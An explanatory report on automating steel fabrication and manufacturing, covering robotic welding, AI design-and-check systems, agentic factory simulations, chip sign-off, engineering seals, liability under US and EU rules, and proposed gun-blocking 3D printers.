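The division of labor is similar in robotic steel welding. The machine files that drive a beam line typically describe the holes and cuts in a single piece, but a welding robot also needs data on which pieces meet and how large each weld should be. Its software can get this from the detailer's model and plan the robot's movements without a human programmer, as AGT Robotics' system did in 2019.

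This makes the weld data in the model more important. A detailer can tell the shop in a drawing note to weld a joint all round, and a human welder will read it. If the weld is in the note but not in the model, the robot has no data showing that a weld belongs there.

Some cells scan the actual steel before welding. Path Robotics, an Ohio company, sells systems that use cameras and lasers to find the joint and generate the robot's path from the scan. This helps the robot weld steel that doesn't quite match the model. People generally still load and clamp the parts, and somebody has to decide what to do if a gap is too wide to weld properly.

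A robot that adapts to the gap also has to stay within the written welding procedure. If the software slows the robot or raises the current to fill a wide gap, it may go outside the range the shop has qualified, and the weld could then fail to comply even if it looks perfect. A shop can prevent this by setting fixed limits in the software, but then the robot will sometimes have to stop and wait for a person.

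The most complete machines also replace the fitter. The Steel Beam Assembler, made by the Austrian company Zeman, takes its instructions from the detailing model and measures the beam. One robot picks up a plate and holds it in position while another welds it on. For beams that suit the machine, nobody has to read a drawing to position the plates.

These are commercial products, so at least some shops have automated the steps from model to weld for some kinds of work. Suppliers have an interest in describing the easy cases. A shop that uses the robot for repetitive beams may still send odd angles and crowded joints to human welders, and the robot's speed is weak evidence of how much of the shop's work it can do.

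No well-documented steel shop goes from the engineer's design to an accepted beam without any human review. In the United States, the approval procedure and the inspection rules in Chapter N would normally rule this out. But when a fabricator exports its own machine files from an approved model, the approval procedure doesn't require a second approval of those files, though a careful shop may check them anyway.

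### Measuring the part and changing the design

Machine tools can already measure a part with a probe and correct the next cut. Using a measurement to change the design is much harder, because the system has to work out why the part failed. RoboBuilder's agents did this from video, but people had to build each robot and judge the result.

A laboratory at Boston University has automated the whole cycle of design, fabrication and testing for a much simpler product. Kelsey Snapp and colleagues described the system in *Superlative mechanical energy absorbing efficiency discovered through self-driving lab-human partnership* (2024). It 3D-prints a small plastic structure, a robot arm moves the structure to a scale and then to a press that crushes it, and software uses the result to choose the next design. The system has tested more than 25,000 structures in search of the one that absorbs the most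 energy.

The researchers had made the problem suitable for automation. Every structure came from the same family of shapes, they measured success by one number, and a failure wasted only a few grams of plastic. People also stepped in to redirect the search, as the paper's title indicates. A steel fabricator can't crush 25,000 beams to find a good one, and its beams may have to last for decades after they pass a test.

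### Which links are closed

The table sorts the links by how people use them in late 2026, and lists the decisions that people still make.

| Link | Status | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Approved steel model to drilling and sawing | Closed in ordinary practice | Whether to approve the model; whether the finished piece is acceptable |
| Steel model to robotic assembly and welding | Closed in some shops, for suitable pieces | Which pieces to give the robot; what to do about bad fits; whether to accept the welds |
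| CAD model to machining program | Partly closed; AI drafts the program | How to finish the program and whether to run it |
| Written request to printed plastic part | Closed in a laboratory demonstration | What to ask for; whether the part is good |
| Product idea to electronic prototype | Demonstrated, with people between the stages | What to build; whether the factory can make it |
| Test result to new design | Demonstrated; fully automatic only for simple parts | How to build and judge anything more complicated |
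| Structural design to accepted steel in a building | Not closed | Whether to seal the design, approve the details and accept the work |

In structural steel, the step from detailing model to beam line is the most fully automated, and recent AI contributed little to it. Beam lines ran on instructions from detailing models years before language models could read a drawing, and fabricators could rely on those instructions because an engineer and a contractor had already approved the model. AI is now moving into the stages before that approval, where people decide what the model should contain.

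## Can software take over the checking?

An engineer who needs an hour to review a connection can't keep up with an AI system that draws a hundred of them in that time. For AI to speed up design much, software will have to do some of the checking too. It could check that a design meets the building code, that a shop can make the part, that the machine program is safe to run, or that the finished part matches the design. Software is much further along with some of these checks than others.

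### Does the design meet the code?

*Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that designs simple structures and checks them against Chinese standards. A user describes a beam, for example, in plain language. An AI agent turns the description into a span, load, material and cross-section, and asks about anything missing or contradictory. The system then draws a preview of the dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for the user to confirm it.

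A conventional analysis program calculates the stresses and the sag, and another ordinary program compares them with fixed limits. A beam resting on supports at both ends may sag by no more than 1/250 of its span, so a 9-meter beam may sag by up to 36 millimeters. If the design breaks a limit, the software lists each violation and its size, and the language model proposes new dimensions. The software then analyzes the structure again, for up to ten rounds. If a passing design scores poorly on safety or economy, the model also proposes three variations.

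One of the paper's examples shows why the recalculation matters. When a beam sags 21 percent too much, the model's instructions are to use a deeper section or a higher grade of material. A higher grade hardly helps a steel beam, because structural steels are all about equally stiff. Depth matters much more, because the sag of a solid rectangular beam is inversely proportional to the cube of its depth. The beam needs to be only ∛1.21 = 1.066 times as deep. A model that chose a higher grade would waste a round, but the beam would still fail the check.

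The researchers ran 44 cases ten times each. Without the repair loop, 56.8 percent of the designs passed, whether the researchers used a single prompt, one agent with tools or five specialized agents. With the loop, 98.6 percent passed. The six or so failures were all frames with poor layouts, which the system couldn't fix by resizing the members. It reported them as failures.

However, the same checker guided the repairs and tested whether they had worked. The 98.6 percent therefore measures how often the loop satisfies its own checker, and we don't know how often the checker is right. The analysis program came within 3 percent of the reference answers on ten standard problems, which is good evidence for its arithmetic. Luo and colleagues leave a blind comparison with registered engineers to future work. The limits they list cover sag, stress and slenderness, but not bolts or welds.

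The loop also cut average material use by 5.8 percent, and the average of each design's lowest safety factor fell from about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues treat the extra strength as waste, which is reasonable if the loads are right. But spare strength also protects against unnoticed mistakes. If the actual load is twice what the user entered, an oversized beam might survive when one trimmed to the limit might not. In the experiments, a script confirmed the preview, so the results don't show how often a real user would catch a wrong load.

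### Can the part be made?

A design can meet the code and still be impossible or expensive to make, as happened when OpenAI's model did not account for the manufacturer's limits. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) addresses one such problem in plastic 3D printing. Each printed layer needs something underneath it, so a downward-facing surface that leans more than about 45 degrees from vertical is hard to print without temporary supports.

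Finding these overhangs takes only geometry. Let n and z be unit vectors, with n pointing outward from a face and z pointing up. For a downward-facing surface, −n·z is the sine of its lean from vertical. This value is 0 for a vertical wall, 0.71 for a 45-degree slope and 1 for a flat ceiling, so a program can flag every face with a value above 0.71.

AgentsCAD reads the part's faces from a design file and uses rules to flag the overhangs. A Claude model then evaluates whether to turn the part over, reshape individual faces, add supports or, as a last resort, split the part. It has two geometry tools that calculate the rotation needed and the overhangs that would remain. Ordinary software makes the changes. GPT-4o, a model from a different company, then checks four rendered views by answering yes-or-no questions about whether the changes appear correct.

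The researchers tried the system on two parts but describe only one, a birdhouse with two round holes that printed as overhangs. The system turned the birdhouse on its side, which fixed one hole, and changed the other to a teardrop shape that can support itself. The rule then detected no overhangs. GPT-4o could not determine from the pictures whether the walls were still thick enough. Two parts are too few to establish an error rate for the whole system.

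The geometry tools were essential. In early runs without them, the model's proposed rotation for a part was +45 degrees when the part needed −30, and its output stated confidently that the overhang was gone.

The overhang rule needs checking as well. The paper's abstract gives a 45-degree threshold, but the formula in its methods section, taken literally, would flag only faces that point straight up. The formula could be a misprint, since the software did find the birdhouse's overhangs, but a mistake in a fixed rule affects every part the program checks.

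The teardrop is also an example of how a manufacturability check can damage a design. A bird can use a teardrop-shaped hole, but a round bearing wouldn't fit properly in one. The software would need data on the hole's purpose, which a file of faces and dimensions doesn't include.

### Is the machine program safe to run?

*LLM-ADAM* (Eslaminia, Cai and colleagues, 2026) checks the G-code for a plastic 3D printer before printing starts. One language model extracts settings such as temperature, layer height and fan speed. Another uses the manuals for the printer and the plastic to produce a recommended range for each setting. Ordinary code then calculates how far each setting falls outside its range. If the recommended range is 190 to 220°C and the G-code sets 250°C, the deviation is 30 degrees, or one width of the range.

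A third language model receives these deviations, the manuals' advice and part of the G-code. It predicts whether the part will be good or have one of four defects: too little plastic, too much plastic, warping or stringing (stray threads of plastic). The researchers used a model for this step because settings interact, so an unusual temperature may be harmless at one fan speed but ruin the part at another.

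Researchers tested the system on programs for 200 printed parts, 40 good and 160 defective. The best combination of models correctly labeled 87.5 percent, compared with 59.5 percent for the best single model working from a single prompt. The single model did not have the manuals, so access to them probably accounts for some of the improvement.

Most of the errors were false alarms. In a preliminary test on 40 files, the best combination mislabeled five, including four of the eight good files. If it also flagged half the good programs in a workshop where two in every hundred are bad, it would flag 49 good programs along with the two bad ones, and the operator would probably start ignoring it. Ordinary good files may trigger fewer false alarms, since some of the good files in the test had deliberately odd settings.

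More seriously, the system doesn't read the whole program. To shorten the file, it keeps only the settings, the start-up commands, the first three layers and the last one. For a part 20 millimeters tall with 0.2-millimeter layers, it would skip the commands for 96 of the 100 layers. Eslaminia and colleagues want to catch malicious edits as well as accidents, but somebody who reduced the flow of plastic at layer 50 could easily escape notice. Conventional software could compare the flow on every layer in seconds.

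The system also predicts print quality, which is only part of safety. Before running a program on a metal-cutting machine, a shop also needs to know whether the tool will hit a clamp. Toolpath simulation can predict such a collision if somebody has entered the clamp's position.

### Does the finished weld match the design?

Much of the visual inspection of a weld is measurement, which suits a machine. A laser scanner projects a line across the weld, and a camera to one side records how the line bends over the metal. Software calculates the weld's cross-section from that bend and measures the weld's size. It repeats this along the joint, so it can find a three-inch stretch where the weld is too small, which an inspector with a hand gauge might miss between two measurements.

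If the arc didn't melt the plate underneath, a weld with a perfect profile may be barely attached, and a scan of its surface won't show that.

Ultrasonic testing can find some of these hidden flaws, and under the traditional method in the D1.1 welding code, part of the verdict is already arithmetic. The technician adjusts the instrument until the echo from a suspected flaw reaches a set height on the screen, and notes the amplification needed, a, in decibels. The flaw's rating is:

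d = a − b − c

Here b is the amplification needed for a standard reference hole, and c is an allowance of 2 decibels for each inch the sound travels beyond the first. If a is 52, b is 40 and the sound travels 5 inches, c is 8 and d is 4. A lower rating means a stronger echo. Under the code's tables, whether the weld passes depends on the rating, the steel's thickness, the probe's angle and, for some flaws, their length and position.

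Software can do this subtraction perfectly. Finding the strongest echo and recognizing that it comes from a flaw is harder, because the edges of a good weld also produce echoes. Iikka Virkkunen and colleagues trained a neural network to do this in *Augmented Ultrasonic Data for Machine Learning* (2021). They scanned a stainless steel pipe weld containing three cracks, then made many more training examples by altering the crack echoes and inserting them into clean parts of the scan. The network detected flaws about as well as human inspectors.

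A newer network might do better, but all the flaws in this test were derived from three cracks in one weld. A steel fabricator would need evidence from its own joints, thicknesses and equipment. A system that misses 10 percent of flaws would find 29 out of 29 only about 5 percent of the time (0.9^29). A perfect score on 29 flawed samples is therefore good evidence that a system finds at least 90 percent of similar flaws, but very little evidence about types of flaw missing from the samples. The fabricator would also have to test good welds to measure false alarms.

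### Why the language model seldom gives the verdict

The three AI systems divide the work in similar ways.

| System | Language model's job | Fixed software's job | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Interpret the request; propose and repair the design | Calculate stress and sag; compare with limits | Fixed software |
| George and colleagues | Choose how to turn or reshape the part; look at pictures | Find overhangs before and after the change | Mostly fixed software |
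| Eslaminia and colleagues | Extract settings and ranges; predict the defect | Calculate deviations | Language model |

The main advantage of fixed software is that people can test it in advance. A solver that gets ten known problems right will get the same ten right next month if nobody changes it. Manufacturers qualify a 3D printer and then freeze its settings for the same reason. A language model may respond differently when the wording of a request changes, so last month's test is weaker evidence of how it will perform now.

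Explanations also have no effect on fixed software. An AI reviewer might be convinced by an AI designer's fluent paragraph about why a thin beam is strong enough, but the paragraph doesn't change the calculated sag. The software's result is also easier to trace, because an engineer can look up the limit and repeat the calculation.

This arrangement works only for questions that someone has reduced to a calculation. There is no known formula for whether a slightly hot nozzle and a slow fan will together spoil a print, so Eslaminia and colleagues used a model's judgment and got many more errors.

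### Errors that survive a successful run

A simulation that runs without errors can still be wrong. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*, measured how often this happens when AI agents build factory simulations. These track parts as they wait for machines, operators and vehicles, and predict how many the factory will finish. Two Claude models worked on 18 tasks, ranging from a single machine to real production lines. In most attempts, an automatic check had to confirm that the simulation could be built and would run briefly without stalling. The researchers then compared its results with their own reference model's.

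Of 243 attempts, 207 gave valid results, six ran out of their computing allowance, and 30 ran normally but gave wrong answers. The build-and-run check was active in 216 attempts and blocked none. When the researchers planted 45 defects in correct simulations, the check rejected only four, all missing connections that stopped production. Comparison with the reference model caught 32.

Half of the 30 wrong answers came from one task that included a lunch break. In 15 of 18 attempts, the agents stopped the machines for the break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part. The simulation counted the break as work and calculated that the operator was busy 94 percent of the time instead of 88. In another task, the description said that demand had doubled, but the starting model already included the increase. The agents doubled demand again in all nine attempts.

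The researchers also wrote eight checks on the simulation's behavior, such as one that no operator should be working while the machine is stopped. These flagged 16 of the 30 wrong simulations and raised false alarms on 21 of the 207 valid ones. They would probably do worse on new work, because the researchers already knew which mistakes to look for. None of the checks detected a misread task, because a simulated factory with four times the original demand can still be consistent.

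A clearer instruction helped more with the lunch-break problem. When one of the agents wrote the same simulation as ordinary computer code, its instructions defined "busy" as working on a part, and the agent got the break right in all three attempts.

Wrong loads are the equivalent problem in a building. Take the 30-foot floor beam described earlier, in a floor where the beams are 10 feet apart. If the designer expects 100 pounds of people and furniture per square foot, each foot of beam carries 1,000 pounds. The standard formula for the sag of a uniformly loaded beam is:

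sag = 5wL⁴ / 384EI

Here w is the load per unit length, L the span, E the stiffness of steel and I a measure of the beam's shape, 890 inches⁴ for this section. The sag is 0.71 inch, within the common limit of span divided by 360, which is 1 inch. If the owner plans to fill the room with library shelves at 150 pounds per square foot, the sag is 1.06 inches and the beam exceeds the limit. A checker given a load of 100 pounds per square foot will always pass the beam, and a better solver will only calculate the 0.71 more precisely.

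### When the designer and the checker share an error

Asking another AI system to check the work adds little if it misses what the first one missed, as in the calculation for two human inspectors. In the task about doubled demand, two different models made the same mistake in every attempt. The nine results agreed, so comparing them would have seemed to confirm the wrong answer.

Both models came from the same company and presumably had similar training. AgentsCAD uses models from two companies, which may reduce shared tendencies. But GPT-4o receives only pictures of the part that Claude and the software produced, so it can't detect that the original file was for the wrong birdhouse.

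Measuring equipment can share errors too. A machine tool that probes its own cuts can miss its own errors, and so can a welding robot that inspects its welds with the scanner that guided its torch. If the scanner reads 5 percent high, a weld that it measures as 5/16 inch is just under 0.30 inch. The inspection report will show the required 5/16 inch, but the weld will be about 5 percent weaker than the drawing requires.

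A more independent check starts from different information. For the library floor, the checker could estimate the load from the owner's description of the room instead of reading it from the structural model. This takes more work than running a check on the model, but AI may make it practical.

In an encouraging example, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira had an agent rebuild an expert's published simulation of a workshop that welds steel nodes for offshore wind turbines. Three versions written as ordinary code took about 14 minutes and $2 each. They agreed with each other but predicted production about 6 percent slower than the expert's model. While looking for the reason, the researchers found that the expert's model reserved the wrong overhead crane for one step. After they corrected it, all nine of the agent's new simulations came within 0.4 percent of the expert's result.

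The crane error was found partly by luck. The written description was based on the expert's model and repeated the error, so the agent's first versions contained it too. People investigated only because the results differed for another reason. Rebuilding a model can reveal that something is wrong, but an error copied into both versions can go unnoticed if their results agree.

### How software signs off a chip

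Chip makers rely on machine checks more than almost any other industry. A modern processor can have billions of transistors, so no person could inspect its whole layout. Software checks every shape in the layout before tape-out, when the designers send the final version to the factory.

One program checks the chip design against the design rules, which come from the foundry, the company that will manufacture the chip. The rules specify things like the minimum wire width, the minimum gap between wires and how far metal must extend around a contact. The foundry bases them on what its equipment can make reliably. If the minimum gap is 40 nanometers and two wires are 38 nanometers apart, the program reports a violation.

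A layout can obey all of these rules and still be the wrong circuit, so another program checks it against the schematic, the diagram of the intended circuit. The program identifies transistors from overlapping shapes, traces the metal between them and lists what connects to what. Comparing this list with the schematic's reveals a missing wire even if the remaining wires are properly spaced.

Designers also use formal comparison, which proves mathematically that two descriptions of a circuit behave identically. A circuit that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, which is far too many to test individually, but a proof covers all of them. Other programs check that signals will arrive on time.

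People still approve the specification, the plan for testing the design, any exceptions to the rules and the decision to tape out. They have good reason to be careful, because the masks used to print an advanced chip can cost millions of dollars. After manufacture, automatic equipment tests the chips electrically, and the factory discards those that fail.

AI designs can go through the same checks. OpenAI reports that its models have improved circuits in its own chip and designs for processor cores based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. If a model proposes a circuit with a missing connection, the comparison with the schematic will catch the error just as it would catch an engineer's.

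Machine sign-off is very good at ensuring that the factory can make a chip as drawn, but like the factory simulations, it can miss errors in the design itself. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor turned out to give slightly wrong answers to some divisions because five entries were missing from a lookup table. The factory had made the chip as designed, so the layout checks did not catch the error. Intel took a charge of $475 million, largely to replace the chips, and the industry made more use of formal proof afterwards. Getting the design right is still hard. In a 2024 survey by Siemens and Wilson Research Group, only about 14 percent of chip projects got a fully working design on the first attempt, and errors in logic or function were the leading cause of the failures.

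### How much of this would work for welded steel

The design rules have close counterparts in steel. AISC requires the centers of bolt holes to be at least 2⅔ bolt diameters apart, or 2 inches for a ¾-inch bolt, and a program can measure every pair of holes in a building. It can also check whether a wrench will fit and whether a welder can reach the joint. Fabricators could adopt more of these checks without waiting for better AI.

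Comparing layout with schematic would be even more useful. Most comparisons of steel models mainly check whether the sizes and positions agree. A program could also list which parts support which others, and compare the engineer's list with the shop's. At the Hyatt Regency, this comparison would have flagged the shop's change from one rod to two, much as it would flag a broken wire in a chip layout.

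Software that compares shop drawings with the original design might still not have saved the walkways. The project engineer dismissed a technician's question about the second rod, and he could have dismissed a software warning too. The original connection was also too weak, and a shop drawing that copied it exactly would have passed the comparison.

The precedent is weakest in manufacturing. A chip foundry writes rules for its own process, makes huge numbers of nearly identical chips, and learns from the ones that fail. A steel code has to cover thousands of shops with different welders, machines and habits. A weld can meet every rule in the model and still crack because the steel was damp or cold. A foundry can also test its chips and throw away the bad ones, but nobody loads each finished building to its design limit, and the owner can't discard it if it fails.

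Software could take over much of the calculating and comparing done ahead of fabrication well before it can accept finished welds on its own. A shop that uses a robot for a few standard joints could narrow this gap by working more like a foundry. It could make test welds over a range of gaps and plate thicknesses, cut them open, and write rules that allow only the combinations that came out sound. Software could then reject any joint outside those limits before the robot started. Ultrasonic tests on a sample of the finished welds, using equipment separate from the robot's own scanner, would help show whether the process was drifting. This approach would suit a shop that makes the same beam connection hundreds of times a month, but not one that makes a different awkward joint every day, because that shop would never collect enough test welds to write the rules.

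## Who is responsible for a part that no person reviewed, and who can refuse to make it?

Software can reject a bad joint, but it can't lose a license or pay damages. If a part that nobody looked at fails, the injured people will look for a person or company to hold responsible. There will usually be one, though that person or company may not have done any checking.

### What an engineer may seal

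US states license engineers and limit which documents they may seal. Many of these rules follow a template from the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are the state and territorial licensing boards. The central rule is that an engineer may seal only work done under their "responsible charge", which NCEES's *Model Law* (2023) defines as "direct control and personal supervision".

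States can add to the definition. The Alabama Administrative Code includes legal responsibility for the work and requires the engineer to have made the technical decisions and exercised professional judgment in everything the plans contain.

The National Society of Professional Engineers reads the rule strictly. Its *Responsible Charge* requires the engineer to be involved from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions or supervise the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews the finished drawings has not been in responsible charge.

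This reading rules out the old abuse of selling an engineer's seal for somebody else's drawings. Taken literally, it would also stop an engineer from sealing a frame that an AI agent designed overnight, however carefully he checked it the next morning. An engineer who had set the loads, chosen the layout and sent back two earlier versions would have a much better claim to responsible charge, even if software had drawn every line.

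The template does not yet explain what a seal means. The 2023 edition defines a seal only as "a symbol, image, or list of information". A proposal in NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) would add that the seal means the engineer is in responsible control of the document. If the proposal is approved at the August meeting, NCEES's procedures would send the wording to a committee and then to another vote at the next annual meeting. Each state would then decide whether to adopt it.

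### What the professional bodies say about AI

The professional bodies agree that the engineer stays responsible. The American Society of Civil Engineers took that position in *Policy Statement 573* (2024), which adds that AI "cannot be held accountable" and can't replace a licensed engineer's judgment. The ACEC Research Institute's *Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), written for engineering firms, also holds the licensed engineer responsible however a project uses AI.

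The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI like other software. Engineers may use it if they review the output and are already competent to do the work. The board concluded that its existing rules were adequate.

The following year, NCEES's members adopted a national position on AI, according to its *Licensure Exchange* (2025). The position calls for engineers to check AI output independently before using it and to document the methods, data and assumptions, and it urges state boards to write their own rules. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors passed the statement on to Idaho's engineers in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026), explaining that it was not state law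 or a state rule. The board had noticed more AI-generated plans and technical analyses across the country.

The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors goes further. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) require an engineer to control the data that goes into the AI system and to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. The engineer should also keep records of the inputs, outputs and checks.

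An engineer can reproduce the output for one floor beam by calculating the sag by hand in a few minutes. This is harder if the AI system compared 10,000 layouts and picked the lightest. The engineer could confirm with ordinary analysis software that the chosen layout is strong enough, but couldn't repeat the search by hand. If the board required engineers to repeat the search by hand, they would lose much of the benefit of AI design. If it accepts a recalculation of the final design, the rule seems sensible, because someone who can redo the calculation is more likely to notice a wrong answer.

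### A ruling on a made-up case

The most detailed ruling comes from NSPE's ethics board, which publishes opinions on hypothetical cases but has no power over anyone's license. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an environmental engineer has to write a report on groundwater contamination at a site and to design changes to the groundwater equipment there. The mentor who used to review the engineer's drafts has retired, so the engineer uses AI for both jobs.

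The engineer checks the AI-written report thoroughly, comparing its main facts with journal articles, but only skims the AI-generated plans. The client then finds that some dimensions don't line up and that the plans lack safety features that local rules require.

The board found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the plans before sealing them. The engineer had directed and controlled the report, but had put the client's private data into an open AI system without permission and left out technical citations.

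The two findings are a little hard to reconcile. The board quoted NSPE's rule that reviewing a document after its preparation is not enough, yet it accepted a report that software had drafted before the engineer reviewed it. The engineer had supplied the information and refined the draft with a few prompts, which perhaps counted as involvement. If so, the board did not say how much direction an engineer must give. The board also said in its discussion that the AI's contribution warranted telling the client, but it concluded that the engineer had no duty to do so unless the contract required it.

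The retired mentor may be the most realistic part of the story. The engineer replaced a reviewer with a drafting tool, which left more to check and one fewer person to check it. The client ended up doing the review, though most clients know less about safety features than the engineer they hired.

### Whether licensing boards have punished anyone

None of these statements cites a case in which a licensing board disciplined an engineer over AI-produced work. In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's board, suggests that an investigator of such work should ask whether AI was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly under professional oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility. She thinks firms should start by using AI for scheduling and correspondence, not for anything that needs a seal. NCEES has not adopted her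 views as policy.

Licensing boards could probably punish careless use of AI under their existing rules. In August 2025 Florida's board disciplined an engineer who had sealed "materially deficient" structural documents for a duplex renovation. The Florida Board of Professional Engineers' *Final Order Joseph Simmons, PE* required him to pay a $1,000 fine and $2,557.95 in costs, and barred him from practicing structural engineering until he passed a 16-hour exam. The board would then review his structural projects at six and 18 months. The charge was negligence, which did not depend on who or what had prepared the drawings.

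A case from the US Virgin Islands is closer to automated approval. An engineer named Nadal had let a surveyor, Callwood, use his seal on land surveys, according to VI Consortium's *Engineering Board Suspends Licenses After Finding Improper Use of Professional Seal*. Nadal had no surveyor's license, took no part in the surveys and had not visited the properties. The seal misspelled his name. Callwood testified that a student had made it on a computer and that it was part of the template for all his surveys, so each survey was sealed without Nadal having looked at it.

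### Why a signature can keep the liability and lose the check

Suppose an AI system designs 100 steel connections and two of them are too weak. An engineer who spends an hour checking each one needs 100 hours. If he catches 80 percent of the errors, he will miss an average of 0.4 weak connections. An engineer who spends five minutes on each needs a little over eight hours, but if he catches 20 percent of the errors, he will miss an average of 1.6, four times as many.

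These catch rates are invented, but both engineers put the same seal on the drawings and are equally responsible for any connection that fails. The owner and the building official can't see the difference in catch rates, and the faster engineer can charge less.

Liability is supposed to make engineers afraid to skip the review, and presumably it does to some extent. But most weak connections never fail, because they never carry their full design load, and those that do fail may do so years later. The Hyatt engineers lost their licenses four and a half years after the walkways fell. An engineer with a deadline on Friday may give little thought to a penalty that would come years later, if at all, especially if insurance would pay most of the damages.

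Holding an engineer liable is still useful when nobody has reviewed the part. It gives injured people someone to sue and lets a board remove a careless engineer before the next project. But neither protects the people under the first weak connection. Liability can also be unfair to the engineer if an employer sets a pace that makes real review impossible and then relies on the engineer's seal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for a system over which they had little control.

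The records that North Carolina asks for could make it easier to detect engineers who approve designs without properly reviewing them. If an engineer has approved 500 AI designs in a row without changing anything, the software may be excellent, or the engineer may have stopped reading the designs. A board could find out which by planting a few known errors or asking the engineer to explain a randomly chosen design.

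### Parts that need no seal

Many manufactured parts never need an engineer's seal. NSPE's *Industrial Exemptions* explains that state laws exempt some organizations and individuals from engineering licensing, and argues for ending the exemptions where public safety is at stake. In another statement, NSPE says that people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. Under that principle, the people who build an AI system for detailing steel could have professional duties alongside the engineer who uses it.

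A company that makes a part without an engineer's seal can still be liable for it. US courts generally hold a manufacturer responsible for an injury caused by a manufacturing defect even if the company took great care, so the lack of human review is not a defense. The law is less settled on whether the software that designed the part also counts as a product, though the European Union has answered that question in legislation.

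### Europe's rules for parts, files and machines

Three EU laws divide the problem between them.

| Law | When it applies | What it covers | Who is mainly responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction Products Regulation (2024/3110) | Mostly since January 8, 2026 | Physical building products, including 3D-printed ones | Company that sells the product under its own name |
| Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 | Goods, software and digital manufacturing files | Manufacturer of the product or of a defective component |
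| Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) | Due to apply from January 20, 2027 | Safety of machines, including safety software | Machine maker, or a company that substantially modifies the machine |

The Construction Products Regulation is gradually replacing the law behind CE marking for structural steel, with older standards remaining in use for each type of product until the EU adopts new ones. The European Commission's 2022 proposal would have treated the data for 3D-printing a construction product as a product. The final definition covers physical items, so a 3D-printed bracket is a construction product but the file for printing it is not. The manufacturer declares the bracket's performance and takes responsibility for it, whoever wrote the file.

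The Product Liability Directive counts software and "digital manufacturing files" as products. A digital manufacturing file contains the information needed to make a physical object by automatically controlling a machine, so the term covers a part program for a mill or a beam line as well as a file for a 3D printer.

Suppose a software company sells a file for a shelf bracket, a shop machines the bracket exactly as instructed, and it breaks and injures a customer. The customer could claim against the shop for the bracket and against the software company for the file. He would have to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone had been careless. If both companies are liable, he can recover the full amount from either, and they can argue over how to split it.

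The directive also affects what a company should record. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. The company can rebut that presumption, but would have trouble doing so without a record of how its software checked the part. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its sale when they judge whether it is defective, so a company that sells a learning controller can't rely only on how the controller behaved at delivery.

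Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property and some loss of data. The directive doesn't cover property used only for business, so a fabricator that scraps forty beams because of a bad file would have to rely on its contract with the supplier. A hobbyist who shares a file for free, outside any business, is not normally liable.

The Machinery Regulation protects people near the machine. If a robot uses machine learning with evolving behavior for a safety function, such as stopping when somebody steps into its path, an outside body must assess that function before the robot goes on sale. A shop can take on the maker's duties if it later changes a machine in a way the maker had not planned and the change creates a new hazard that needs new protection. The change can be digital, so a fabricator that connects its own AI controller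 to a welding robot might legally become a machine manufacturer.

But a machine can meet all these safety requirements and still drill a beam in the wrong place. The other two laws cover that defect, because this regulation deals only with the safety of people near the robot.

### Who can say no

Responsibility determines who pays after a part fails, but a refusal can keep the part from being made at all. Refusal often depends on somebody noticing that an order looks wrong. For example, a machinist who receives a drawing for a lifting hook in brittle cast iron may ask what the customer plans to lift, and decline the job if the answer worries him.

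The value of being able to refuse depends partly on what happens to the person who does. An engineer of record is in a strong position, because the project usually can't get a permit without the engineer's seal. Engineers also have a duty to speak up. Under the wording of another motion before NCEES in 2026, engineers who learn of a violation involving an error that may endanger the public must report it to the licensing board and should report it to other authorities where appropriate.

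A shop worker has less protection. Federal safety rules let an employee refuse a task mainly when he reasonably fears it could kill or seriously injure him and there is no time to fix the danger another way. They don't clearly protect a welder who refuses to make a beam because it might hurt somebody else in ten years. Some workers refuse anyway, as the fitters at the Hyatt reportedly did.

People also refuse inconsistently. One machinist may turn down a job that another shop accepts, and a worker who needs the wages may not object. An automatic service could apply the same rule to every order, but it will reject only the kinds of order that somebody has programmed it to recognize. A machine tool without such a program will cut whatever it is sent.

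### Teaching printers to refuse guns

Lawmakers have tried hardest to automate refusal for 3D-printed firearms. In 2013 the Texas group Defense Distributed released files for a mostly plastic pistol, and later designs are more reliable. Under US federal law, people who may legally own a gun can generally make one for themselves at home, as long as it sets off metal detectors. Some states are much stricter. Since 2018, New Jersey has banned giving unlicensed people files for printing guns, and California restricts milling machines sold mainly for making guns.

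Early in 2026, lawmakers began trying to regulate the printer itself. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed requiring 3D printers sold in the state to have technology that blocks the printing of guns. Washington State's HB 2321 and California's AB 2047 took a similar approach. The bills relied on what their drafters called a firearm blueprint detection algorithm to check each file before printing. California's bill, as introduced, called for state standards for the software and a ban from 2029 on selling printers that did not meet them. New York's proposal, as introduced, also covered machines that cut material away, so it could have applied to an ordinary CNC mill in a machine shop.

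Photocopiers can refuse to copy banknotes because central banks print a special pattern on the notes for copiers to recognize. The designer of a gun has no reason to add one, so supporters' common comparison between these copiers and machines that refuse to make guns is weaker than it sounds.

A program can compare a file with a list of known gun files. This is fast and causes few false alarms, but it misses new designs and altered copies. A program can also judge the shape, which lets it recognize some new designs. But many gun parts are tubes, springs, pins and blocks, and so are many parts of pumps, toys and bicycles. Checking at the printer is harder because the printer usually receives G-code, which describes the movements of the nozzle, so the software first has to work out what those movements will make.

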